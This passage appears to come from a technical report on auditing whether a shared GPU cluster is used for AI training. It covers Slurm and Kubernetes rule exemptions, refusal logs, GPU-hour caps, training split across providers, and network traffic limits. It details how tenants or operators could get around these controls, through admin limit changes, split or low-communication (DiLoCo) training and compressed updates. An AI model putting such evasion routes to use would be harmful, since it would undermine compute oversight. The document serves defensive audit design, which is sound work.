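The simpler rules are still worth having on a cluster with an honest operator. They stop tenants who didn't know that fitting an adapter counts as training, and those who hoped nobody would mind. A tenant determined to train has to describe the job falsely, which makes it harder to claim a misunderstanding later. But the rules don't provide evidence about the jobs that the scheduler accepted.

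### Ways around the rules

An auditor should first check who is exempt from the rules. The sample submit script that SchedMD distributes with Slurm accepts every request from root, the account with full control of a machine, and a comment in the code marks this as deliberate. The function that checks later changes to a job has the same exemption. Many operators probably start from this file, so the auditor should expect to find the exemption in real clusters.

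Slurm administrators can alter anything on the controller as if they were root, according to SchedMD's *User Permissions*. Account coordinators, who are often managers of research groups, can change the limits of users in their own accounts but can't raise them above the parent account's limits. The auditor needs a list of the administrators and coordinators and should ask whether any of them also run research jobs.

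A job can also change after the scheduler accepts it. Slurm checks new jobs and changes to existing jobs with separate functions, so rules written only in the function for new jobs don't cover later changes. Administrators can still exceed some limits. Eranna (2023), in *timelimit beyond 10 days for single job*, asked how to extend a job past its partition's limit, and a SchedMD engineer demonstrated with a one-hour job. Slurm denied an ordinary user's request to extend the job to two hours, but it allowed an administrator to make the same change while the job was running.

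Administrators can also change limits temporarily. SchedMD's *Root user start job from queue bypassing accounts and queue limits* (2023) advises an administrator who wanted to let more of a user's jobs through to raise that user's limit, wait for the jobs to start and then restore the old value. Slurm does not stop running jobs when a limit is lowered, so the jobs would continue. This is ordinary administration, but a configuration check the next morning would not reveal the change.

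Kubernetes has a similar problem, because most of its admission rules are objects inside the system they protect, and a sufficiently privileged user can delete them. Version 1.36 introduced a way to load rules from files on the server's disk before the server accepts any requests. According to the Kubernetes project, a rule loaded this way can block the deletion of ordinary rules. The feature was experimental and off by default in that version. Anyone who can edit the files can still change the rules.

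Interactive sessions are hard to check because the scheduler grants a node before the tenant types any commands. Slurm has no batch script to save for these sessions, and the submit script doesn't receive their environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start. SchedMD's sample script limits interactive jobs to four hours but sets no limit for batch jobs. On Kubernetes, a tenant can open a command line inside a running container. EIDF blocks this when the container belongs to somebody else, and a stricter operator could use admission rules to block it in every case. Many interpretability researchers work interactively in notebooks, so a total ban on interactive sessions would seriously disrupt their work. Limiting sessions to one or two GPUs seems more reasonable.

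Finally, the scheduler may not control every GPU. An operator might keep a few nodes aside for testing, give administrators direct logins, or take a broken node out of service and forget that its GPUs still work. The scheduler's records won't include anything that runs there. The auditor should compare the scheduler's list of nodes with purchase records and a physical count, and ask for an explanation of each difference.

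### Reading a refusal log

Suppose the refusal log shows that the scheduler rejected a request for 16 nodes under rule 3 at 14:05 on 3 March. If the record is genuine, rule 3 was active at that moment for that tenant and submission method. The log doesn't show that the rule was active an hour later, or that the jobs the scheduler accepted were harmless. A long list of refusals has the same limits, and a dishonest operator could lengthen it by submitting bad requests itself.

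An empty refusal log can mean that every tenant complied or that someone disabled the rule. On a busy cluster, it should make the auditor suspicious, because honest tenants make mistakes, such as forgetting to state a time limit or copying an old script that requests two nodes. If such mistakes normally cause 20 refusals a month and occur independently, the chance of a month with none is e^−20, or about one in 500 million. A disabled rule or a broken log is much more likely. On a quiet cluster that expects only two refusals a month, the chance is e^−2, or about 14%, so an empty log is weak evidence either way.

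A Slurm log may also be empty because of the default logging level. The sample script sends most of its refusal messages to the user and to the controller's log at the "debug" level. The controller's default level is "info", which leaves out debug messages, according to SchedMD's configuration manual. A site that uses the sample script with the default settings could refuse hundreds of jobs and keep almost no record of why. The accounting database won't record these refusals, because the submit script refuses a request before a job exists.

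The operator should therefore write every refusal at the ordinary log level, with the time, the user, the requested values, the rule number and a hash of the policy in force. Recording acceptances in the same way lets the auditor check that every job in the accounting database has a matching acceptance. A job without one must have come in by another route. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* describes rejection counts and audit notes that carry the name of the rule, so an auditor can compare two separate records of the same refusals. All these records need protection against editing, which a later section covers along with compute accounting.

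Refusals are most useful for helping the auditor decide which jobs to check first. If a tenant requests 16 nodes, is refused and then submits 16 one-node jobs within the hour, the auditor should look at those jobs before sampling others at random. They may well be legitimate, since tenants are supposed to split their work this way under the policy.

### Testing the barrier

#### Comparing configurations

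The auditor first compares the policy that both sides approved with the live settings. On Slurm, this means getting the values from the running controller and the accounting database, because the files on disk can be misleading. If the submit script disappears or even a small error breaks it while the controller is running, Slurm falls back to the previous working version, so an auditor who reads the broken file sees rules that aren't in force.

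The comparison should cover the submit script's functions for new and changed jobs, the enforcement setting, each QOS and its override flags, and the list of administrators. On Kubernetes, it should cover the bindings, their actions and the conditions that exempt requests. Larger Kubernetes clusters may run several API servers, which load their own rule files and do not synchronise them. Each server publishes a hash of its current rule files, so the auditor can check whether the files differ between servers.

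A single comparison covers only one moment, so it can miss a limit that someone raised for ten minutes and then restored. To catch such changes, the auditor needs a record of every change over the period. Slurm's accounting database keeps a list of changes to users, accounts and limits, and the operator should export it regularly to a place where its own administrators can't edit it.

#### Submitting known violations

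To test the whole path, the auditor submits a positive control, which is a request that breaks one rule and obeys the others, so that a refusal can be traced to that rule. With five rules and four routes (batch, interactive, web or program interface, and a change to an existing job), a full set is 20 tests, though not every combination will exist on every cluster. A test job that gets through should only report that it started. Each set also needs a few legitimate jobs, because otherwise a scheduler that refused everything would pass.

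The operator agrees to the tests in advance, but not to specific dates. The requests should come from ordinary tenants' accounts, with the tenants' cooperation, because a dishonest operator could enforce the rules on the auditor's account and exempt everyone else. Afterwards, the auditor looks for each test in the refusal log. If the scheduler refused a test but didn't log it, the log is faulty. If the log contains all the tests and nothing else, it doesn't have the ambiguity of an empty log, at least for the times and accounts that the auditor tested.

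The number of tests needed depends on how long a rule might have been off. If it was off for a fraction f of the month and the auditor submits n tests at random times, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a rule that was off 10% of the time, 29 tests give a 95% chance of noticing. If it was off for a single four-hour period in a 30-day month, the auditor would need 538 tests for the same chance. Someone cheating could turn the rule off for much less than four hours, because it has to be off only while the scheduler accepts the job. Random tests are therefore good at finding rules that never worked, but the auditor has to rely on the record of changes to find brief, deliberate gaps.

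The auditor should also submit a small training job that complies with every rule the scheduler can check. The scheduler will presumably accept it, which would show the operator and the auditor what the rules miss. The job can also test whether GPU measurements later flag it. It has to delete the model it trains, and the operator has to list it as an agreed exception in the no-training claim.

#### Matching records with activity

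Neither of these tests will find a job that bypassed the scheduler. To find one, the auditor compares the scheduler's record of each node, minute by minute, with measurements of the node's activity. Power is a convenient measurement to start with. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts under load and only a small fraction of that when idle, so a node with eight busy GPUs is easy to tell from an idle one.

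| Scheduler's record | Reading from the node | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Job running | Busy | Normal, whatever the job is computing |
| Job running | Quiet | A stalled or wasteful job, or a faulty reading |
| No job | Quiet | Normal |
| No job | Busy | Maintenance, a lost record, or work outside the scheduler |

The comparison has to be made for each node separately. The example cluster has 92,160 node-hours over 30 days, so a 1% mismatch in the monthly total would be about 920 node-hours, enough for about 550 of the fine-tuning jobs at peak speed. On a single node, one of these jobs appears as 100 minutes of heavy activity with no job on record.

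Slurm can collect some of the readings itself. SchedMD's configuration manual lists add-ons that read each node's energy use from a small management computer on its circuit board, and others that count network traffic. These add-ons are off by default and measure whole nodes, so the figures for a particular job are meaningful only if it has the node to itself. An operator that wants readings it can tie to a single job should give each job a whole node, although this leaves GPUs idle when a tenant needs only one.

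Some mismatches will be innocent, so the auditor should check Slurm's job-recording settings before accusing anyone. Slurm holds records in memory when it can't reach its accounting database, and by default it discards some of them once that store is full, including records of jobs starting. The operator can make the controller shut down instead, which protects the records but stops the cluster. Accounting is off unless the operator sets it up, and one option stops Slurm from recording jobs at all.

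If a busy node still has no explanation, the operator should isolate it, preserve its disks and find out who logged in. If every busy minute matches a job, the auditor has good evidence that tenants weren't bypassing the scheduler, provided the operator reports the readings honestly. If the auditor can't trust the operator to do that, it needs its own meters.

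## Capping GPU-hours so that split-up training stays small

The example policy stops every job after four hours, but a tenant can submit another job by hand and resume from a checkpoint. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint with everything needed to resume is roughly 100 gigabytes. A storage system that moves 2 gigabytes a second can save or load it in under a minute, so splitting a run into four-hour pieces wastes less than 1% of the tenant's time.

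Colleagues can also take turns, each continuing from the previous person's checkpoint, or several jobs can train copies of the model at once and combine their updates. Parts of the training can run on another provider's machines. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares splitting up training in these ways to "structuring" in finance, where a customer breaks a large payment into small ones to stay below the bank's reporting threshold.

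The operator therefore has to limit the total across jobs as well as each single job. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not the tenant keeps it busy.

### Converting GPU-hours into training

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. (The opening table rounded this up to 10^15.) If a training program reaches 40% of that peak, one GPU-hour gives

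989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

The largest job under the example policy, eight GPUs for four hours, uses 32 GPU-hours and performs about 4.6 × 10^19 operations.

| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours at 40% of peak | Four-hour, one-node jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^17 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Tuning 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^19 | 34 | 2 |
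| Training 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10^21 | 5,400 | 170 |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 220,000 | 6,900 |
| A run of 10^25 operations | 10^25 | 7 million | 220,000 |

The smallest run takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. The run that trains an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch uses 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that the Chinchilla study found makes the best use of compute. Its 170 jobs, run back to back, would occupy a single node for 28 days. The last row is the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk, as Ansari notes. The whole example cluster would need about 286 days to reach it.

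The four-hour limit does little to stop the billion-token tuning job, which a slightly more efficient program would finish within the limit. It is useful for longer runs because they have to go back to the scheduler every four hours, and the scheduler can then check the tenant's running total.

The 40% is an estimate of what a competent tenant achieves, so an auditor can't use it as a firm upper bound. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so at full peak it could do about 7 × 10^18 operations in an hour, five times the working figure of 1.4 × 10^18. Nobody trains at full peak, but a careful tenant could beat the working figure by a fair margin.

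### What billing records can show

Commercial cloud providers already keep most of the records needed for a cap. Their billing records chiefly cover what hardware each customer reserved and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) judges these records highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Customers can more easily influence power and utilisation readings by changing the job, though this usually makes the job less efficient.

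A provider can use the billing data to estimate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget: the peak speed of the reserved chips, times the hours, times an assumed average utilisation. A customer's total across all jobs is an upper limit on the size of any single training run among them, though the estimate doesn't reveal what any job was doing. Disguising a training run doesn't get around this limit because, as Seferis and Fist point out, a tenant can add fake activity on top of training but can't reduce the computation that the training needs.

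A research cluster may not bill its users, in which case the GPU-hours have to come from the scheduler's accounting database. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns in a guide to sharing GPU clusters that the Slurm scheduler records GPU use only after the administrator adds GPUs to the list of resources it tracks. Slurm can't add GPU use to the records of earlier jobs, so the operator has to change this setting before the period the claim covers.

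All of this assumes the operator is honest. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when the compute provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, and they call for additional outside scrutiny in such cases.

### Caps on users, projects and periods

The limits administrators normally set don't cap total GPU-hours. Most of those in the AWS guide restrict the length of a job, the number of jobs, or the number of GPUs in use at once. A tenant who never holds more than eight GPUs at a time can still use 5,760 GPU-hours in 30 days, enough to train the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Tenants can sometimes exceed the limits on GPUs in use, too. In AWS's test of a four-GPU cap, Slurm refused a batch request for five GPUs but granted an interactive one, and the guide recommends adding a per-job limit to prevent this.

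Slurm can limit total GPU-minutes, but the recorded usage decays, with a default half-life of seven days. A tenant who runs jobs steadily can therefore use about three times the nominal cap in every 30 days. The operator can reset the counter each month instead, but then a tenant can use one month's allowance on the 31st and the next month's on the 1st.

A cap on a rolling period avoids both problems. Before accepting a job, the scheduler checks that

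GPU-hours used in the last 30 days + GPU-hours reserved by queued and running jobs + GPU-hours requested ≤ cap.

Without the middle term, a tenant could submit all 170 jobs in one afternoon, and each would pass. When a job ends early, the operator credits the unused hours back. Slurm's submit script has to be fast, so it should only look up the totals, and a separate program should keep them up to date.

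The scheduler should run this check on each user, each project and any larger group under common control. Capping each user alone achieves little, because twelve people in a laboratory who may each use 500 GPU-hours a month have 6,000 together, which is again enough for the 8-billion-parameter run.

The hard part is finding out which customers belong together. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that auditors use allocation logs, billing records and usage figures to add up the operations each cloud customer receives. To find buyers who hide behind intermediaries, they propose that chip exporters collect ownership structures and the names of directors and major shareholders. They rate the compute audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

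A university or institute has an easier job than a commercial cloud because it usually knows who employs and supervises its users. It could pool the GPU-hour allowances of accounts that share a supervisor or a budget, and of accounts whose jobs read each other's output files. Pooling will sometimes penalise a genuine collaboration between two groups, which then needs an exception. It will also miss tenants who collude but have no visible connection, so five such tenants could together use five times the cap.

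### How low a cap would have to be

A rolling cap limits the speed of a run but not its final size, so the operator has to decide how long a patient tenant might keep training. Seferis and Fist assume that developers of the largest models want to finish within about 18 months. To prevent the 8-billion-parameter run over the same time, or about 18 periods of 30 days, the operator has to set the cap at 5,400 / 18 = 300 GPU-hours per period, less than half of what one GPU provides when running continuously.

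The table compares that cap with two looser ones, each applied to a whole linked group. The times are calculated assuming steady use at 40% of peak.

| Cap per 30 days | Time to train the 8-billion-parameter model | Time to train GPT-3 | 10-million-token tuning runs per 30 days | Groups needed to use the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GPU-hours | 18 months | 60 years | 890 | 2,458 |
| 2,000 GPU-hours | 81 days | 9 years | 5,900 | 369 |
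| 18,000 GPU-hours | 9 days | 1 year | 53,000 | 41 |

The last column shows the difficulty. The example cluster offers 737,280 GPU-hours in 30 days. If about 40 groups share it equally, each gets enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch every nine days. The operator can prevent that with a cap of 300 GPU-hours per group, but the 40 groups would then use less than 2% of the cluster. Such a cap could be practical on a small cluster with many users. On a cluster like this one, it would make sense only if nearly all the work ran under permits, and the operator would then be relying on the permits rather than the cap to prevent training.

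Caps are therefore good at ruling out very large runs. A run of 10^25 operations would need every GPU for most of a year, so no group could come close under any of these caps. A cap of 2,000 GPU-hours also rules out runs the size of GPT-3, and under a cap of 18,000 they take a year of conspicuously heavy use. Whether the caps rule out training a model of a few billion parameters from scratch depends on how many groups share the cluster.

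No usable cap prevents fine-tuning. Even the tightest cap in the table allows 890 small fine-tuning runs a month. Each run takes 20 minutes, which is enough time for only about 30 million tokens of inference at the same efficiency, so a cap below 20 minutes would also prevent analysis. Caps also have no effect on merging models or editing weights.

The protection also weakens over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5,400 GPU-hours to train today would take about 600 in two years. The operator should review the cap at least yearly, and convert it to the new chips' GPU-hours whenever faster chips replace the H100s.

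In policy debates, training runs below a threshold are often acceptable. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds are effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. A claim that a cluster is not used for training rules out training even harmless models, so a cap on GPU-hours can limit how much training takes place but can't make the claim true.

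### Runs split across providers

A tenant who reaches the cap on one cluster can continue on another. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could catch this if they recorded each job's hardware, duration and network traffic, knew who their customers were, and reported large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers worldwide can train the largest models.

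The method first compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and network bandwidth between nodes. A job that exceeds any of them is classed as at least "potentially training". For each customer, the method then adds up these jobs in two groups: those that ran one after another, and those that ran in parallel while exchanging more than a set amount of data. If a combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

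For consecutive jobs the argument is convincing, since the total GPU-hours are the same however the tenant divides the run. Parallel jobs are harder to handle because the method links them by the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist concede that it would fail if the parts could train almost independently. They thought this unlikely for the largest models, partly because the published experiments they cite on low-communication training (where groups of GPUs rarely exchange updates) had covered models of up to about a billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses results from a much larger distributed run, Covenant-72B, which spent 94.5% of its time computing rather than waiting for data. Limits on network traffic between nodes address this problem more directly than GPU-hour caps do.

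Rahman and Tajdari (2026) observe in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the sorting step also depends on each provider recognising training on its own GPUs. The thresholds that Seferis and Fist suggest are far too high for a research cluster. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest flagging single jobs at 10^24, which would take every GPU in the example cluster 29 days. Every piece of the 8-billion-parameter run would count as "non-training", and the method would never add the pieces up. Lowering the thresholds a lot doesn't quite fix this, because the tenant can split the run into smaller pieces. An operator with a single accounting database can skip the sorting and add up all the jobs, which is what a rolling cap does.

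Nobody has such a database across providers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect training split in parallel across providers to be hard to detect unless the providers share information, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a sharing system like those banks use against fraud. Heim and colleagues hope that scale may make splitting harder. If a regulator sets its threshold just above today's largest models, a next-generation model with ten times the compute would have to be split among more than ten providers to stay under it, and few companies can supply even one share. But a run of 5,400 GPU-hours fits easily on one small provider's machines, so scale is no obstacle to a run that small.

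The operator doesn't have to detect training split across clusters to check the no-training claim, because any piece of a training run changes a model and so breaks the claim, wherever the other pieces ran. From the caps, the operator can state that no linked group used more than 2,000 GPU-hours in any 30 days outside a permit. It can't conclude that nobody used the cluster to help train a large model, because the cluster may have supplied only the last few hours of a run that began elsewhere.

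### Honest users and exceptions

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, an early proposal for identity checks on cloud customers, proposed a compute threshold high enough to leave most developers alone, which was possible because it was concerned only with the largest models. A cap on a research cluster can't spare ordinary users in the same way, because ordinary analysis often uses far more compute than the training that the operator wants to prevent. Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders, would have taken about 44,000 GPU-hours at 40% of peak, or 22 months' allowance under a cap of 2,000 GPU-hours a month.

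GPU-hours also overstate how much computation analysis uses. Text generation leaves much of a GPU idle, and a researcher thinking in front of a notebook leaves nearly all of it idle, but both use up their allowance as fast as someone training at full speed. The operator could instead count measured operations against the allowance. That would be fairer, but tenants can influence that measurement, while they can hardly influence the record of GPU-hours. It seems better to keep the simple measure and grant exceptions generously.

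An exception should be a new allowance with its own number, limit and end date. If an administrator just raises a group's ordinary cap, the higher figure tends to stay there, and the log won't explain it. For the team that wants one node for three days to train an autoencoder, the record might look like this:

```
permit:      041, for the vision-language group and its linked accounts
work:        train one sparse autoencoder on a registered model
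allowance:   576 GPU-hours, 3 to 10 March, one node
approved by: two named people outside the group; one read the code
used:        561 GPU-hours in 4 jobs (job numbers attached)
result:      one helper model saved, hash recorded
```

The operator fills in the last two lines afterwards from the accounting database. Refused applications belong in the same register, because an auditor who sees only approvals can't tell whether any were refused. For urgent work, such as a safety test before a model's release, one person could approve a small allowance at once and a colleague could review it the next day.

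A permit is also the easiest way to hide forbidden training. At the same efficiency, 576 GPU-hours would be enough to tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 17 billion tokens. Jobs under a permit therefore need closer measurement than ordinary jobs, and the auditor should check what share of the cluster's GPU-hours they use. If that share is 5%, the caps cover most of the work, but at 60% the auditor should spend most of the audit on the permits.

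## Limiting network traffic between nodes

Several tenants can get around GPU-hour caps by each training a copy of one model within their own allowances and then combining the results. To combine them, their nodes must exchange data over a network the operator controls. An interconnect limit restricts how much data may pass between nodes or groups of nodes, whatever the data contains.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea of limiting network traffic between nodes to a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart worked out the details the same year. They expected the method to need physical access to the machines and minor changes to existing technology, but no access to anyone's code.

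### Why training fills the network

When a model trains on many nodes, each node typically holds its own copy and processes different text. After the backward pass, each copy has its own gradients, one number for every weight. The nodes average these numbers before updating, so the copies stay identical. This exchange happens at every training step, and its size depends on the model, not the text. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradients are 16 GB at two bytes each.

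Copies of a model that only run inference don't need to synchronize with each other. Each one receives a prompt and returns an answer, and a token of text takes about two bytes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference in network traffic between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They assume that a training step takes about 10 seconds and that each node sends and receives a full set of gradients in that time. For inference, they assume a group of 72 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens a second.

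Training: 2 × 671 × 10^9 weights × 2 bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second

Inference: 72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens a second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes a second

They round these to 10^11 and 10^6, a 100,000-fold gap. The step time is a rough guess, but a step ten times as long would still leave a gap of nearly 20,000-fold.

Training and inference differ in how much traffic they need between copies of a model, not within one copy. If a model is too large for one GPU, its parts exchange large amounts of data for every token in both training and inference. The limit therefore has to apply to traffic between groups of GPUs that can each hold a whole model. On the example cluster, the natural group is a node.

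### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested such a limit on two rented Microsoft Azure nodes, each with two A100s, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. Scher supervised the project, so the test isn't an independent check of the earlier proposal.

Two of the jobs were ordinary training. One fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps on C4, a large collection of web text, and the other fine-tuned a small Mixtral model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Three more ran inference: Llama 2 70B answered text queries, Stable Diffusion XL generated images from captions, and Wan2.2 generated five-second videos. A small program on each node read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database.

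Both training jobs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s between the nodes, while text inference stayed near 10 kB/s. Image generation peaked near 700 kB/s with one request every two seconds. Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because each clip takes so much computation that results appear less often.

From these readings, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed two alerts, one at 1 MB/s and one at 2 GB in an hour, choosing the numbers mostly by looking at the graphs. The hourly limit is stricter for steady traffic, since 2 GB an hour averages 0.56 MB/s. If image generation stayed at its 700 kB/s peak for an hour, it would move about 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alert. An operator whose tenants study image models would need a higher limit, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend fitting limits to the work on each cluster.

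The experiment used only four GPUs, and the text model fitted inside one node. The gap between training and text inference is so wide that it will probably persist on better hardware. The experiment is weaker evidence about research clusters, because it left out experimental jobs that are neither standard training nor standard inference.

### Training with few exchanges

DiLoCo, the best-known method of low-communication training, removes the exchange at every step. It adapts an older technique for training on data that has to stay on many separate devices. M groups of GPUs start from the same weights θ, and each trains alone for H steps. If group m ends with weights θ_m, the groups average how far they have moved,

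Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θ_m),

and a second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights. Every group then starts again from the result. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) puts the reduction in synchronisation at roughly a factor of H, at some cost to the quality of the combined update. Rahman gives a picture of the problem: two copies may descend parallel valleys, and their average may lie on the hill between them.

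Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with the nodes exchanging data every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Instead of a steady 2 GB/s, the nodes sent nothing between occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s. These bursts were at least 150 times the 1 MB/s limit, so they triggered the alert. But this was a basic version of the method, and exchanging every 500 steps could in principle reduce traffic by more than the roughly hundredfold achieved here.

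An alert and a hard cap affect this kind of training very differently. The table shows how long the network would take to move the data from each run and to load two ordinary models at two bytes per weight.

| Data to move | At 2 GB/s | Capped at 1 MB/s | Capped at 2 GB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training run, 10 TB | 83 minutes | 116 days | 208 days |
| DiLoCo run, 100 GB | 50 seconds | 28 hours | 50 hours |
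| Loading an 8-billion-parameter model, 16 GB | 8 seconds | 4.4 hours | 8 hours |
| Loading a 70-billion-parameter model, 140 GB | 70 seconds | 39 hours | 70 hours |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time. This is true of ordinary training, but their own DiLoCo run would need only 28 hours of transfers at that speed, which a patient tenant could accept. The same limit would delay an honest researcher loading a 70-billion-parameter model by more than 28 hours.

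A cap works best with an alert for any job whose traffic stays close to the cap for hours. Text inference at 10 kB/s uses 1% of the cap, so the operator should ask about such a job.

### Newer methods

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out that plain DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak rate during bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, lowers both by exchanging one part of the model at a time. In the July experiment, the bursts revealed the training run, so an alert on peak rates will probably become less useful as such versions spread. An alert on the hourly total should remain more useful.

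In Google's newest version, the groups also don't wait for each other. Each sends parts of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and leaves out stalled groups. In Google's tests, these models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones on text and image tasks. An auditor therefore can't assume that all the nodes in a training run will exchange data at the same time.

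Compression could also undermine the limit on total hourly traffic. According to Rahman, the Covenant-72B run compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The same compression would shrink the DiLoCo run's 100 GB to about 0.7 GB, well below the allowance for a single hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test compressed updates, and they list the minimum traffic a dangerous training run would need as an open question.

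Rahman also simulated large training runs over ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, which carry 12.5 MB/s, and found that training cost about three times as much as on a single site. Two sites kept about 80% of the efficiency of a single cluster, while 625 sites kept only 15%. The threefold cost doesn't apply directly to a cap of 1 MB/s, which is less than a twelfth of the speed Rahman assumed, but it does suggest that a cap at ordinary internet speeds would be too loose. Ansari also reports warnings that controls on interconnects are becoming less useful, because large-scale training can now manage with a hundredth of the bandwidth.

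Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* reaches a much more optimistic conclusion, but about a different problem. The design limits each rack of 72 GPUs to 125 MB/s and sends every request to a randomly chosen rack, so that one rack can't easily pass data to another specific rack. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours. An AI system (Claude) produced the analysis behind this estimate, and nobody has built the design yet.

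Much of that barrier comes from memory. DiLoCo needs each group to hold a complete copy of the model and its training state, which for a model that large would take the memory of 36 to 71 racks. In the example cluster, memory would not stop each node from training its own copy of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a node with 640 GB can hold the training state of a model with up to 40 billion parameters, or fewer after allowing for activations.

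### How low to set the limit

Proposed limits for a single rack differ by more than a thousandfold. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests 100 kB/s for a rack equivalent to about 100 H100s, while Lucid Computing proposes 125 MB/s. The post divides the text that Google's models process by the number of chips Google has, which gives about 20 kB/s per rack, and sets the limit higher to leave some room. Lucid Computing assumes a rack working at full capacity and allows for long conversations that users resend with every request, and for images, which could bring in 30 to 60 MB/s.

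One exchange of 16 GB takes 44 hours at 100 kB/s but about two minutes at 125 MB/s. A two-minute transfer would barely slow a tenant who exchanges updates every few hours. A limit high enough for every legitimate use may therefore also allow DiLoCo to run with little delay.

Limiting traffic is easier on a research cluster because the example policy already restricts an ordinary job to one node. Such a job doesn't need to contact another tenant's node, so the operator can set the default traffic limit close to zero and grant exceptions, instead of looking for a single limit that suits everyone. The forum post mentions the even simpler measure of disconnecting the fast cables between racks.

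### Alerts, caps and network hardware

The July experiment mainly tested alerts, which the operator can investigate without slowing permitted work. But the transfer may be over by the time someone reads the alert. A cap on traffic takes effect immediately, but it slows permitted transfers as well as forbidden ones.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a team could install simple software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. Their own monitor took readings only every 15 seconds, so its alert on transfer rate could miss short bursts, although the hourly total would still include them. It also ran on the machines it was measuring, so whoever controlled those machines could falsify the results. They say an average developer could do this.

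On a cluster with an honest operator, a tenant can change a traffic limit set on the node only with administrator rights there. The operator can prevent this by enforcing the limit in the network switches or in a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network card with its own processor and memory. According to NVIDIA, when a BlueField DPU starts up, the server has no network access until software on the card's processor has loaded its rules. A tenant who takes over the server would still have to break into the card to change the limit.

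Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 the hardware firm Amodo built a prototype of such a limiter, which uses DPUs to limit network traffic for individual trays (removable units of servers or GPUs in a rack). They consider its success further evidence that interconnect limits are practical.

A limiter has to hold very fast links to a tiny fraction of their capacity. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* gives the speed of current links between racks as 100 to 800 gigabits a second. A cap of 1 MB/s would leave a 400-gigabit link with 1/50,000 of its capacity. The paper also reports that a BlueField-3 could fingerprint passing data at only about 162 gigabits a second, less than half that link's speed. This matters for schemes that record the content of traffic, which the section on compute accounting covers, but a limiter only has to count bytes and hold them back.

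Covering every network is more likely to be a problem than speed. NVIDIA explains that AI clusters have a front-end network, which connects users and applications to the cluster, and a separate, much faster network that connects the GPUs. CoreWeave's *What are the bandwidth limits per instance or public IP* tells customers to use the fast network for training on several nodes. A limit on the ordinary Ethernet network alone would therefore miss the network built for training. The monitor in the July experiment covered only the main Ethernet card and the links inside each node. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a complete monitor would have to cover every network card and the management networks.

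An auditor can test whether the traffic limits cover every declared network by having two cooperating tenants send a few gigabytes of random data between their nodes over each network in turn. The auditor then checks whether the transfer triggered an alert, or times it to see whether it was slowed. The test needs no training code. It won't find undeclared networks, so the auditor also has to compare the cabling with the operator's diagram.

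If the operator might be dishonest, the auditor can't rely on a programmable network card (DPU) that the operator's staff can reprogram. Lucid Computing suggests placing two limiters in series, one built by each side, so that either can enforce the limit. The limiters don't work if data can bypass them. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point about network taps, which must intercept all or nearly all communication to work. In its European test installation, Lucid plans to enforce network restrictions with a programmable network card and a traffic shaper.

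### Loading models and saving activations

Even a purely analytical job exceeds the limit when it starts, because the model's weights have to reach the GPUs. This happened in the July experiment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the auditor judge traffic over a longer period, allow rare bursts, or let weights in at full speed from a trusted server that has already checked them.

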